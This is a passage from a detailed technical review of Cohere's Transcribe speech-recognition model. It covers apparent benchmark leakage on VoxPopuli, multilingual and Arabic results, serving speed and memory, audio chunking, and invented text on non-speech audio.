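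Another possible cause is a speech decoder built from a language model whose training text included test transcripts. Lebryk and colleagues cite earlier research that found such leaks but only a small effect on error rates. This wouldn't explain Transcribe's behaviour, because Cohere did not build its decoder from a pretrained language model.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model learned VoxPopuli's transcription patterns from its official training portion. If the transcripts there also omit opening courtesies, a model trained on them would learn to omit "Thank you" in similar recordings. Even "1 amendments" could be a systematic error. EU documents often write 1,600 as "1 600", with a space, and a processing step that dropped the second part would leave the same mistake in many transcripts. Cohere hasn't said whether it used VoxPopuli for training, and its check for overlap with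 test recordings would not remove such patterns.

This explanation fits the copied errors better than the silenced numbers, because a model can't infer a missing number from style. The sound of a recording might hint at its date, and so at a likely year, but that seems too little information to recover 36 percent of the hardest numbers. Some memorisation of the test data or closely related material remains possible.

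The amount of training data may also matter. Most of the models that copied many errors, including Transcribe, had less than a million hours of training audio. Qwen3-ASR, with about 40 million hours, copied far fewer. But the models differ in many other ways, so this is only a lead for further research.

One argument in the models' defence is that speech recognisers are supposed to use context, and Lebryk and colleagues agree that a speaker's voice and the recording conditions can be legitimate evidence. A human stenographer might leave out "Thank you, Mr President" to follow a house style. But a user would expect to choose that style rather than have the sound of the recording determine it, and writing "1" for 1,600 is wrong in any style.

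Hume AI has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, it offers to evaluate companies' voice models, and doubts about public benchmarks make that service more attractive. However, the scripts and the models' raw transcripts are public, and Artificial Analysis supplied the human corrections, so other researchers can rerun the main comparison without relying on Hume AI's judgement. Eric Bezzam of Hugging Face also co-wrote the summary.

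### How much the copied errors are worth

Transcribe's 5.87 percent on VoxPopuli ranked fourth in Cohere's table, though VentureBeat reported that only Zoom's model had beaten it. VentureBeat also presented VoxPopuli as a test of different accents, but the copied errors make the score harder to interpret as a measure of how well Transcribe handles accents or anything else in the speech.

A rough estimate of their effect is possible. About 3 percent of the reference words are wrong, and Transcribe copied 30 percent of those errors. If it had written what the speakers said instead, its word error rate would have been higher by

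0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

That would raise its VoxPopuli score from 5.87 to about 6.8 percent. A second estimate gives a slightly smaller increase. Five hours of speech at 150 words a minute is 45,000 words, and the 1,113 flagged errors are 2.5 percent of that, so the increase would be about 0.75 points.

VoxPopuli is one of eight test sets in the leaderboard's average, so Transcribe's average would rise by 0.09 to 0.11 points, from 5.42 to between 5.51 and 5.53 percent. This change is small, but larger than Transcribe's 0.05-point lead over Zoom's model. If nothing else changed, Transcribe would have started in second or third place, about level with Granite 4.0 1B.

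The same calculation raises Canary Qwen's average error rate from 5.63 to about 5.72 percent, which leaves it well behind Transcribe. The study did not include Zoom's model or Granite 4.0 1B. Zoom's model had the lowest VoxPopuli error rate in Cohere's table, and models in the study with lower error rates tended to copy more, so copying may have improved its score too. It is therefore uncertain which model would have come first without the copying.

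Correcting the references would have a larger effect on the comparison with Whisper. Transcribe's error rate on VoxPopuli was 3.7 points lower than Whisper's. Corrected references would remove the errors Whisper got for writing what the speakers said, and add errors where Transcribe had copied the references' mistakes. If each model wrote either the spoken words or the reference's version in every disputed place, the gap would shrink to about 2 points. Transcribe would still be clearly better on these speeches.

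These estimates cover only one test set. The researchers also used LibriSpeech for the silenced numbers and spellings, but did not measure copied errors there. They did not test the other five sets, which include AMI, the meeting recordings that gave Transcribe its first place. The total effect on Transcribe's average could be larger than 0.11 points, and there is no evidence yet on whether its meeting score has the same problem.

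Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to the leaderboard. According to Lebryk, it covers all the models and shows how often each one copies VoxPopuli's reference errors and how often its spelling changes to match the public test sets. In the study, Transcribe copied the reference errors 30 percent of the time. Readers can use the tab to check a high-ranking model for copying before treating a narrow lead as a real difference in accuracy.

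Cohere does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. When it announced Transcribe 2 on 7 December 2026, it again put the model's position on the Open ASR Leaderboard first among its selling points. It also added a choice between verbatim and clean transcripts.

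## Human comparisons and the thirteen other languages

Cohere ran one comparison in English and another in some of the other languages, in which people chose between two transcripts of the same recording, but it published few details. This method needs no reference transcript, so a model gains nothing from having learned the mistakes in a benchmark's references. Outside English, Transcribe does well on public test sets made up almost entirely of recordings of people reading aloud. It did much worse on Arabic dialects, and within four months of the release Cohere published a separate model for Arabic.

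### Cohere's head-to-head test

Trained annotators compared Transcribe's transcripts of real-world audio with those of competing models. Cohere asked them to prefer the transcript that better preserved the speaker's meaning. They also considered whether each transcript contained invented text, had the right names, and reproduced the exact words in a suitable format.

These criteria cover much that WER misses. An annotator can penalize "Thursday" for "Tuesday" more than a missing "to", and reward good punctuation. But the criteria can conflict. If a speaker says "we we should wait", a verbatim transcript keeps the repetition, while many readers would find a tidier version more usable. Cohere does not say how annotators weighed the criteria against each other.

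Press reports put Transcribe's average win rate at 61 percent, where 50 percent would mean that annotators liked both models equally. Cohere has not published the number of clips or annotators, how often the annotators agreed, or where the audio came from. Without the number of comparisons, it is impossible to say how much of the 11-point margin could be chance. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the 95 percent interval is roughly

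p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 61 percent win rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 54 to 68 percent with 200 comparisons. The interval narrows to 58 to 64 percent with 1,000 comparisons and widens to 47 to 75 percent with 50, a range that includes an even result. If several annotators judged the same clips, their choices are not independent and the real interval is wider.

The win rate also depends on how Cohere treated ties. If a tie counted as half a win, 61 percent could mean that annotators preferred Transcribe in 40 percent of cases, the rival in 18 percent and neither in 42 percent. A preference based on one comma also counts as much as one based on an invented sentence, so the win rate can't be converted into a number of errors avoided.

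Cohere takes the agreement between its benchmark scores and the human test as a sign that Transcribe's accuracy carries over to practical use. This is plausible, and real-world audio is the right material for checking it. But Cohere chose the recordings, the competing models and the instructions, and several models did better than Transcribe in independent tests on other English recordings.

In the other languages, Cohere compared Transcribe only with open models, and it covered only some of the thirteen. It reports strong results there as well.

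### What the test sets contain

Cohere's chart shows each language's average error rate across up to four test sets. In FLEURS, people read sentences from Wikipedia aloud. In Common Voice 17, volunteers record themselves reading sentences. Multilingual LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, and WenetSpeech consists of Mandarin speech from the internet and meetings.

Cohere used each set only for the languages it covers. Multilingual LibriSpeech includes seven of the thirteen (German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch and Polish), and WenetSpeech includes only Mandarin. For the twelve languages other than Mandarin, the chart covers only read speech, with no counterpart to AMI, the meeting recordings on which Transcribe's first place in English depended.

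For Mandarin, Japanese and Korean the chart gives character error rates (CER), which don't depend on how software divides the text into words. The Mandarin sentence 明天下午开会 ("meeting tomorrow afternoon") has six characters and no spaces. If a model gets only the first character wrong, the CER is 17 percent. The word error rate (WER) is 33 percent if the software finds three words, but 25 percent if it splits the last two characters into separate words. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports a WER of 40 percent and a CER of 29.6 percent for the same set of Mandarin transcripts.

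*FireRedAudio* (2026), a paper on a general audio model, removes the spaces from Korean text before counting characters. Vietnamese puts a space after every syllable, so its "word" error rate is closer to a syllable error rate. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) uses characters as its main measure for every language because what counts as a word differs across its 11 writing systems. Cohere's mix of units is common, but it means that all thirteen languages can't be ranked from best to worst.

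### Fourth place in five European languages

The Open ASR Leaderboard's multilingual ranking covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. It uses FLEURS, Multilingual LibriSpeech (except for German) and CoVoST-2, whose recordings come from Common Voice. Hugging Face ran the models itself, but on the same kind of speech as in Cohere's chart.

In late March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues listed Transcribe fourth, and second among open models. These are some of the word error rates in percent:

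| Model | Open | French | German | Italian | Portuguese | Spanish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 3.28 | 2.27 | 2.58 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | No | 3.74 | 2.34 | 3.94 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 3.23 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | Yes | 4.13 | 3.01 | 3.91 | 4.40 | 3.04 | 3.70 |
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 4.05 | 3.84 | 3.44 | 5.60 | 2.81 | 3.83 |
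| Whisper Large v3 | Yes | 6.36 | 4.26 | 4.69 | 4.96 | 3.65 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Yes | 5.74 | 4.12 | 5.61 | 6.29 | 3.87 | 5.11 |

This is a good result for a model of Transcribe's size. Transcribe beat Voxtral Small, which has twelve times as many parameters, in French, Italian and Spanish. Qwen3-ASR, which did better than Transcribe in most of the independent English tests, was well behind in all five languages.

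Transcribe is weak in Portuguese, where four open models, including Whisper Large v3, had lower error rates. Voxtral also had a clear lead over it in German. Cohere wrote that Transcribe "outperforms or matches the best open-source model" in each of the thirteen languages on the benchmarks the company tracks, but that does not hold for German or Portuguese on this leaderboard.

The average in the table differs from the plain mean of the five language scores, which is 3.95 for Transcribe and 3.70 for Voxtral. Transcribe ranks fourth either way, but its gap to Voxtral is nearly twice as large with the plain mean.

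### One test in all the languages

The makers of Handy, an offline dictation app, ran a compressed version of Transcribe on FLEURS in all 14 languages. Compression is unlikely to have hurt it much, since compressing the model further made no measurable difference in any language. The results outside English were:

| Language | Error rate (%) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3.24 | 2.86–3.61 |
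| Spanish | 3.97 | 3.56–4.39 |
| German | 5.06 | 4.53–5.65 |
| Portuguese | 5.18 | 4.71–5.66 |
| French | 5.23 | 4.72–5.77 |
| Polish | 6.15 | 5.51–6.85 |
| Dutch | 7.16 | 6.15–8.15 |
| Vietnamese | 7.39 | 6.80–7.98 |
| Greek | 8.96 | 8.23–9.73 |
| Arabic | 13.60 | 12.12–15.16 |
| Japanese (CER) | 5.13 | 4.48–5.84 |
| Korean (CER) | 6.57 | 5.50–7.65 |
| Mandarin (CER) | 11.18 | 10.19–12.21 |

Among the models Handy tested, Transcribe ranked first in one of the 14 languages and tied for first in two more. It did worst relative to the top model in Japanese, English and Mandarin. Its English error rate was 5.08 percent, 1.6 times that of the best model.

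On FLEURS, Whisper Large v3 was ahead of Transcribe in 10 of the 14 languages. This is hard to reconcile with the Open ASR Leaderboard, where Transcribe leads Whisper in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Only four languages remain outside Whisper's 10, so Whisper must be ahead in at least one of those five on FLEURS. The difference may be partly because the leaderboard's multilingual ranking also includes Multilingual LibriSpeech, whose training portion Cohere used.

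Larger general models do better still. *FireRedAudio* reports FLEURS error rates for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus of 2.25 percent in German, 1.77 in Spanish and 2.28 in Portuguese, each a little under half of Transcribe's. Its Arabic rate was 4.00 percent, less than a third of Transcribe's. Text preparation may differ between the two tests, so the ratios are rough, but the gap is largest in Arabic even on read sentences.

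In Japanese, Handy's *best model by language* ranks Transcribe fourth of 20. Fun-ASR-MLT-Nano leads by a wide margin with a character error rate (CER) of 2.32 percent. The models in second to seventh place all fall within Transcribe's interval, so its exact rank among them means little.

Scores on read sentences are also a poor guide to how well Transcribe handles other Japanese speech. *cohere asr ja*, a hobbyist's adaptation of the model for general Japanese and anime, comes with scores for the original model on two further test sets. The original's CER was 22.0 percent on "tedx" and 29.8 percent on "jsut-book", and missing characters made up at least half of the errors on each. The hobbyist retrained only the decoder, which lowered the CER on "tedx" to 14.4 percent. The encoder's vectors must therefore have contained much of the speech that the original decoder left out.

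### Transcribe Arabic

More than 300 million people speak Arabic natively, in roughly 30 varieties. They share a written standard, Modern Standard Arabic, but everyday speech differs from it and varies by region. Many speakers also code-switch, or change languages within a conversation, especially at work.

On 7 July 2026, Cohere (2026) released Transcribe Arabic, a version of the March model with the same size and architecture, trained further on data covering dialects, professional vocabulary, Arabic mixed with English, and varied recording conditions. It supports all major Arabic dialects and English, including English with an Arabic accent, but none of the March model's other 12 languages.

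In one example that Cohere picked, a speaker asks about a company's AI projects, mixing Gulf Arabic with English phrases such as "customer experience" and "network optimization". Against the 29-word reference, Transcribe Arabic made two errors, Whisper Large v3 made nine and the original Transcribe made 20. Whisper kept most of the English but replaced dialect words with standard ones. The original Transcribe wrote "internally" in Arabic letters and "customer" in a mix of Arabic and Latin letters.

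The documentation lists code-switching as supported, but Cohere's model card still warns of inconsistent results on mixed-language audio. The warning has the same wording as the one in the original model's card, so it may be left over.

For a broader test, Cohere used the ranking that Wang, Alhmoud and Alqurishi (2025), in *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard*, set up to compare open models across dialects. These are the word error rates in percent:

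| Test set | Speech | Transcribe Arabic | Original Transcribe | OmniASR LLM 7B | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Saudi television | 37.47 | 60.11 | 41.61 | 55.96 |
| Common Voice | Read sentences | 5.82 | 8.17 | 8.75 | 17.83 |
| MASC clean | YouTube | 19.60 | 8.66 | 19.69 | 24.66 |
| MASC noisy | YouTube | 27.07 | 19.01 | 29.29 | 34.63 |
| MGB-2 | Broadcast news and debate | 15.54 | 25.33 | 14.13 | 16.26 |
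| Casablanca | Conversation in eight dialects | 49.71 | 62.71 | 56.46 | 71.81 |
| Average | | 25.87 | 30.67 | 28.32 | 36.86 |

Transcribe Arabic took first place from Meta's OmniASR with a lead of 2.45 points, far larger than the original Transcribe's lead in English. (Cohere's announcement gives 15.54 for clean MASC, but only the model card's 19.60 fits the average.) Its error rate on conversation is still almost 50 percent, so a person would have to correct a great deal. Some of the errors arise because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. The error rate on the same recordings is 20.66 percent when measured by character.

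The original's scores are too uneven to reflect only its general ability in Arabic. On clean MASC it had 8.66 percent, while the other 13 models in Cohere's table had between 19.60 and 27.47, but on MGB-2 it was the worst of the 14. The original may have learned the transcription conventions of MASC or similar material in training, as it seems to have done with English parliamentary speeches. Further training on other Arabic data would then have made it follow those conventions less closely, which would explain why the specialised model does worse on both MASC sets.

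Spelling probably explains much of the original model's poor MGB-2 score. Its word error rate there was nearly ten points higher than the new model's, but its character error rate was close, at 9.28 percent against 8.40, so many of its words must have been wrong by only a letter or so. In another of Cohere's examples, the original ends three words in ه where the reference has ة, two letters that often sound alike at the end of a word. On SADA, by contrast, the original's character error rate was 45.44 percent, against 34.62 for Whisper, so it lost or misheard a large part of the speech.

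Cohere also had native speakers rate Arabic transcripts from one to five on overall accuracy, keeping the speaker's dialect, and writing English terms in Latin letters. Transcribe Arabic scored higher than Whisper and the original Transcribe on all three. In direct comparisons, raters preferred it to Whisper 95.8 percent of the time. They did not compare it with OmniASR, the previous leader.

The March model did less well on English with an Arabic accent. Raters preferred Transcribe Arabic to the March model in 77.2 percent of tests (odds of about 3.4 to 1), but to Whisper in only 52.6 percent (about 1.1 to 1). If preferences are consistent across the three models, these odds imply that raters would choose Whisper over the March model about three times in four, even though Whisper's average on the English leaderboard is two points worse.

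Cohere's claim in March that Transcribe matched the best open models in every language had some basis for Arabic. The original model beat OmniASR on Common Voice, one of the test sets in Cohere's chart. But the Arabic in those sets was all read aloud, and the gaps appeared in television and conversational speech. The chart also includes only read speech for Greek and Vietnamese.

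## Speed, memory and serving

On the Open ASR Leaderboard, Transcribe has an RTFx of 524.88, which means it transcribes an hour of audio in about 7 seconds. It reached that speed on a data-centre graphics card processing dozens of clips at once. On laptops and older gaming cards, users have measured speeds of roughly 3 to 30 times real time, or 2 to 20 minutes per hour of audio.

### The leaderboard's measurement

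Srivastav and colleagues ran the open models on an NVIDIA A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. They used batches of 64 clips, or smaller ones if 64 did not fit. These are some of the speeds from the ranking for short English clips:

| Model | Type of decoder | RTFx | Time for one hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 3,390 | 1.1 s |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 2,730 | 1.3 s |
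| Canary 1B v2 | Transformer | 749 | 4.8 s |
| Cohere Transcribe | Transformer | 525 | 6.9 s |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 418 | 8.6 s |
| Granite 4.0 1B Speech | Language model | 280 | 12.9 s |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Language model | 148 | 24 s |
| Whisper Large v3 | Transformer | 146 | 25 s |

In offline throughput, Transcribe is three times faster than Qwen3-ASR and Whisper Large v3, less than twice as fast as Granite, and a quarter faster than Canary Qwen. The wording on the model's download page, "up to three times faster", is therefore more accurate than Cohere's advertised "offline throughput three times higher than similarly sized competitors". NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2, which has half as many parameters, is faster than Transcribe.

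The two Parakeet models are five to six times faster than Transcribe because they avoid most of the work of writing text token by token. A CTC model predicts a token or a blank for every encoder vector, all in parallel. The transducer still works in steps, but each step uses a very small network, which also predicts how far to jump ahead in the audio. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues reported a larger advantage for these designs over language-model decoders, of 10 to 100 times.

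The transducer and the CTC model make more mistakes than Transcribe, with average error rates of 6.05 and 7.40 percent against its 5.42. On one A100, the transducer would process 1,000 hours of audio in 18 minutes and Transcribe would take just under two hours, a wait most users would probably accept. Speed matters more for a million hours, which would take the transducer 12 days and Transcribe 79.

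Speed can vary widely between setups. uv-scripts' *Transcription*, a set of ready-made scripts on Hugging Face, includes a test on 33 hours of 1940s radio drama. The model took 12.3 minutes on the same type of A100. That is an RTFx of 161, less than a third of the leaderboard's figure. The scripts use batches of 16 clips by default, which may explain part of the difference. On an L4, a smaller data-centre card, the RTFx was 28.

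### Why a small decoder is faster

The decoder runs once for every token, so a graphics card working on a single clip has to fetch all the decoder's weights from memory each time. Fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose a clip needs 100 tokens and the card can read 2 terabytes a second, about the rate of an A100. The table compares a model with Transcribe's proportions to one with those of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Both have roughly 2 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each.

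| | Small decoder | Large decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters | 1.9 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Decoder parameters | 0.17 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Data read for the encoder, once | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Data read for the decoder, 100 times | 34 GB | 340 GB |
| Minimum reading time | 19 ms | 170 ms |

The model with the small decoder needs about a ninth of the reading time. Actual run times are longer because the card also has to do the arithmetic and start each operation.

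Batching reduces this advantage. With 64 clips in a batch, the card reads the decoder's weights once per step for all 64, while the encoder's arithmetic still grows with every clip. This may be why Transcribe is only 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-ASR on the leaderboard.

Even in batches, the decoder can take up most of the inference time, as Żelasko and colleagues found when they profiled the original Canary-1B. Canary-1B's RTFx on the leaderboard was 235, compared with 2,728 for a CTC model of similar size without such a decoder.

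### Serving many requests at once

A transcription service with many users receives clips of different lengths at unpredictable times. The serving program vLLM combines such requests into batches. It was efficient for language models, but it padded all audio to a fixed length before encoding it. Cohere worked with vLLM's developers to change this.

Take four clips of 5, 10, 15 and 35 seconds. If the fixed length is 35 seconds, the encoder has to process 140 seconds of input for 65 seconds of sound, and more than half of its work is wasted. The new version avoids most of this waste in three steps:

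1. The scheduler, which decides what the card works on next, can run encoder requests of different lengths side by side. A short clip no longer has to take up as much room as the longest one allowed.
2. The encoder's convolution layers still need clips of equal length within a batch, so vLLM pads each clip to the longest one in its batch. If the three shorter clips form a batch, they take up 45 seconds of input instead of 105. The software sets the padded positions to zero before each downsampling layer, so that they don't affect the speech next to them.
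3. After the encoder, the software removes the padding and packs the remaining vectors end to end. The four clips produce 63, 126, 188 and 438 vectors, or 815 in total, where equal lengths would take 1,752. The software also records where each clip starts and ends, so the decoder's attention layers use only the vectors that belong to the clip they are transcribing.

The decoder then writes one token per step for each clip in progress. When a clip finishes, vLLM replaces it with a waiting one, as it already did for text.

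Cohere reports that these changes made Transcribe up to twice as fast, but it does not describe the test. The gain must depend on the mix of clips, because a batch of equally long clips has no padding to remove. On the radio dramas, uv-scripts measured an RTFx of 214 with an experimental vLLM script, a third faster than with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Long recordings yield many pieces of similar length, so removing padding probably accounts for little of that gain. Cohere contributed the changes to vLLM, where other speech models can benefit from them.

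### Cutting and rejoining long recordings

The software cuts an hour-long recording into between 103 and 120 pieces of 30 to 35 seconds. The pieces don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can transcribe many at once. In the leaderboard's ranking for long recordings, Transcribe still had an RTFx of 418. Canary Qwen's RTFx was 418 on short clips but fell to 16 on long recordings.

The software cuts audio into pieces that do not overlap. Hugging Face explains that the five-second "overlap" setting in the code is only the stretch in which the software looks for a quiet place to cut. Speech Technology wrote that the pieces overlap, an easy mistake given the setting's name.

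If a person talks for five seconds without a pause, the quietest tenth of a second may fall inside a word, for example in the brief silence before a "t". Cutting there leaves neither piece with the whole word. Overlapping the pieces avoids this, but the software then has to remove the words that appear twice. Second State's *Cohere Transcribe in Rust*, a version of the software in another programming language, overlaps them by five seconds. The vLLM script from uv-scripts sometimes leaves a few duplicates at the joins.

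Splitting audio into pieces can also cause punctuation errors. In the Hugging Face discussion *Can Cohere somehow handle punctuation and capitalization on chunk boundaries?*, a user gives the example "Best of them come from the UK.", which became "Best of them. Come from the UK." when the audio was cut after "them". The leaderboard's word error rate would not change, because all the words are right. This user had split the audio with a separate voice activity detector (VAD), which marks where people speak, and requiring longer pauses before a cut did not solve the problem. Cohere's own splitting carries the same risk because it also transcribes each piece without the text around it.

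Splitting audio into longer pieces would mean fewer joins. According to the code of parakeet-rs, another Rust version, 35 seconds is the length of the training clips, not a hard limit, and much longer audio "transcribes fine". The developer gives no error rates to support this. Computation in the attention layers also grows with the square of each piece's length.

### Does it fit on a consumer graphics card?

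ChatAI's *Cohere's New Voice AI Model Rivals Top Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reported that Cohere designed Transcribe to run on consumer graphics cards. Its 2 billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, and the model needs additional working memory to run.

*How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) provides measurements for Transcribe Arabic, which has the same size and architecture. The tests used a Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation card with 24 gigabytes:

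| Audio | Clips per batch | RTFx | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 16 | 157 | 4.8 GiB |
| Short clips | 32 | 222 | 5.2 GiB |
| Longer call recordings | 1 | 15 | not given |
| Longer call recordings | 16 | 80 | not given |

The model would therefore fit on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory. In the discussion *Gibberish output on Apple Silicon (MPS and CPU)*, a user reported running a Danish model with Cohere's architecture on a GTX 1070, an 8-gigabyte gaming card from 2016. It ran at about 28 times real time and used at most 5.2 gigabytes. The user needed an older version of the Transformers library because the Danish model produced nonsense with newer ones.

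The claim about consumer cards is true, but their owners shouldn't expect the leaderboard's speeds. López, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages*, ran several of Transcribe's rivals on an RTX 3090, a powerful gaming card, one clip at a time. Canary 1B v2 had a median RTFx of 20, compared with 749 on the leaderboard, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 10, compared with 148. The card is slower than an A100, but the gap is probably due more to running single short clips, which leave most of the card idle.

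Transcribe slows down in the same way. In the *Cohere Transcribe* guide for Huawei's Ascend chips, 100 Arabic clips averaging 4.4 seconds took 47 seconds to transcribe, an RTFx of only 9.4. The guide also warns that vLLM can run out of memory on these chips if the maximum context length is too high, because one of its tables grows with the square of that length.

### Compressed versions and other devices

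Developers have also adapted Transcribe for computers without an NVIDIA card. Many of these versions are quantised, meaning they store each weight with fewer bits. OpenVoiceOS tested its version on a desktop processor, an AMD Ryzen 5 7600. OpenASR's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026*, a set of files for a program that runs speech models locally, comes with measurements on an Apple M1.

| Device | Bits per weight | File size | Speed on the processor | Speed on the graphics chip |
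|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 5 7600 | 32 | 8.3 GB | 3.3× | not tested |
| Ryzen 5 7600 | 8 | 2.1 GB | 5.3× | not tested |
| Apple M1 | 16 | 4.1 GB | 3.8× | 9× |
| Apple M1 | 8 | 2.4 GB | 3.1× | 9× |
| Apple M1 | 4 | 1.5 GB | 4.0× | 10× |

On the M1, quantisation cuts peak memory use from 5.1 gigabytes at 16 bits to 2.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, but it saves hardly any time.

Compression seems to have little effect on accuracy. The 8-bit version from OpenVoiceOS changed two of four transcripts, adding a comma and misspelling a rare name. OpenASR found no change, but it tested only one 11-second clip. Handy's test is better evidence because it was much larger, and further compression made no measurable difference in any of the 14 languages. Compression may still cause more errors in rare names, since these would hardly affect an average.

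Second State measured its Rust version on an M4 Mac Mini. The first request, for a 5.4-second clip, took 8.3 seconds because the computer had to prepare code for its graphics chip. Later requests took 0.4 seconds, about 13 times real time. A 60-second file took 2.5 seconds, or 24 times real time. This could overstate the speed for speech, because the file may have been a synthetic tone, as in another Second State test, which may have left the decoder little text to write.

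Cohere links to a browser demo that runs the model on the user's graphics chip through WebGPU, but gives no speed for it. It also lists a version for Apple computers in the mlx-audio library and one for long recordings called nano-cohere-transcribe. This fast version transcribed 18 minutes of audio in 2.36 seconds, about 460 times real time, on hardware that Cohere doesn't name.

Canary 1B v2 may be a better choice than Transcribe for a laptop. In Handy's tests, an 8-bit version of Transcribe ran at 8.0 and 3.0 times real time on the two setups Handy uses to represent its users' computers. Canary ran at 13.2 and 6.7 times real time, with a file less than half the size and a slightly lower English error rate. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was slower than Transcribe, at 3.8 and 2.0 times real time, but had the lowest error rate.

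A server can also run the model without a graphics card. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, Transcribe Arabic ran at 9.2 times real time on 16 processor threads. At that speed, 1,000 hours of audio would take about four and a half days.

### Why high throughput doesn't mean live captions

People who read live captions care less about throughput than about how long each word takes to appear. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports a speed of 208 times real time for another model and notes that this does not measure the delay a user would experience. Measuring that delay would require, among other things, the time to the first token, the time the system takes to detect that someone has stopped talking, and the network delay.

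If the software waits for a piece of audio to end before it starts, a simple estimate from *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) applies:

delay ≈ c + c / RTFx

where c is the length of the piece. On Second State's Mac Mini, the first word of a 5.4-second clip would appear about 5.8 seconds after the speaker began it. A faster computer could remove at most 0.4 seconds of that. Shorter pieces would reduce the delay much more, but they would give the model less context and create more joins.

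The released version of Transcribe can't stream. A streaming model transcribes speech as it arrives, using little or no later audio, but Transcribe's encoder needs a complete clip. In vLLM's code, the downsampling layers combine each frame with both earlier and later ones, and the encoder stores nothing from one piece of audio to the next. The encoder's attention layers also use later audio, as Hume AI's experiments with added conversation showed.

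A developer can imitate live captions by using a voice activity detector (VAD) to find pauses and sending each phrase to the model as soon as it ends. The text then appears one phrase at a time, which is good enough for dictation but less suitable for captioning a lecturer who rarely pauses.

Models built for streaming can be less accurate than Transcribe or too slow for live captions. In Handy's English test, Nemotron 3.5 ASR Streaming was about twice as fast as Transcribe, but its error rate was 7.90 percent, compared with 5.08 percent for Transcribe. Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime ran at 0.9 and 0.6 times real time on Handy's hardware, so its captions would keep falling further behind the speaker.

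## Use in practice, known failures and the second version

According to Cohere's documentation, users of the March model have to name the language of each recording, can't rely on the model for speech that mixes languages, and get neither timestamps nor speaker labels. Other software can fill most of these gaps. A more serious problem is that the model sometimes writes text when nobody is speaking, and a reader can't tell an invented sentence from a spoken one. Transcribe 2, which Cohere announced on 7 December 2026, removes most of these limits but still doesn't label speakers.

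### One named language per recording

Cohere trained the model on single-language audio with a language token in the prompt, so a German recording marked as Dutch is unlike the training data. A company with a multilingual archive first has to sort its files by language, either manually or with a separate language detector.

Sorting audio by language doesn't help when people switch languages mid-sentence, because one language token applies to a whole piece of up to 35 seconds. Cohere did not train the model to transcribe such speech. It has seen the model transcribe some mixtures of English and another language correctly, but performance is inconsistent, according to its model card. Transcribe Arabic handles Arabic mixed with English, but it too lacks timestamps and speaker labels, according to Cohere's documentation.

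On 31 March 2026, in a discussion of Cohere's release on the forum Hacker News, one user wrote that Transcribe doesn't seem to accept a custom vocabulary or any background text. Another wrote that such text can help a model choose between names that sound alike. If the text identifies Caitlin as an accountant and Kaitlyn as an engineer, the model can pick the right spelling when someone asks Kaitlyn to review code.

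A third user ran seven systems on 248 recordings of people saying British postcodes. Transcribe got 148 right (59.7 percent), while the best system, from Soniox, got 176 (71.0 percent) and ElevenLabs Scribe v2 got 170. The scores are uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so Transcribe's exact rank is unreliable, but the gap to Soniox is probably real. Postcodes are a hard test because the rest of the sentence gives no clue to the letters, and one wrong letter makes the whole code wrong.

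### Text that nobody said

Cohere warns that Transcribe is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds", and says that most models with an attention-based decoder share this fault. The probability of a transcript y for a recording x can be split up in a way that helps explain it:

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log p(x | y) − log p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the text is in the training data, and p(x | y) is how well the sound fits the text. The last term is the same for every transcript. With clear speech, one transcript fits the sound far better than the others, so the model outputs that one. With the hum of an air conditioner, no sentence fits much better than any other, so the model outputs a common phrase. The right answer is an empty transcript, but developers usually cut training recordings down to the speech, so empty transcripts are rare in the data and their p(y) is tiny. The model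 behaves roughly as if it computed these terms separately, though it doesn't.

The decoder's design adds to the problem. To output nothing, it has to produce the end marker at the first step, which it almost never had to do in training. Cross-attention also doesn't give it a clear signal to stop. The attention weights always add up to one, so the decoder receives a mixture of the encoder's vectors even when none of them contains speech.

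*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that fits this account. The team bypassed single encoder blocks in two Conformer recognisers without attention-based decoders. Bypassing the final block changed nearly every transcript, but the resulting text was garbled or repetitive. None of the 354 outputs that the team judged was a fluent invention. Poor information from the encoder may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a model to invent sentences.

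Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured how often five versions of Whisper write words for 1,810 clips that contain no speech. These are the percentages for three of them:

| Clips | Number | Whisper Large v3 | Whisper large-v3-turbo | Malaysian version of turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 16.7 |
| Music | 600 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 31.0 |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9 | 80.7 | 9.3 |

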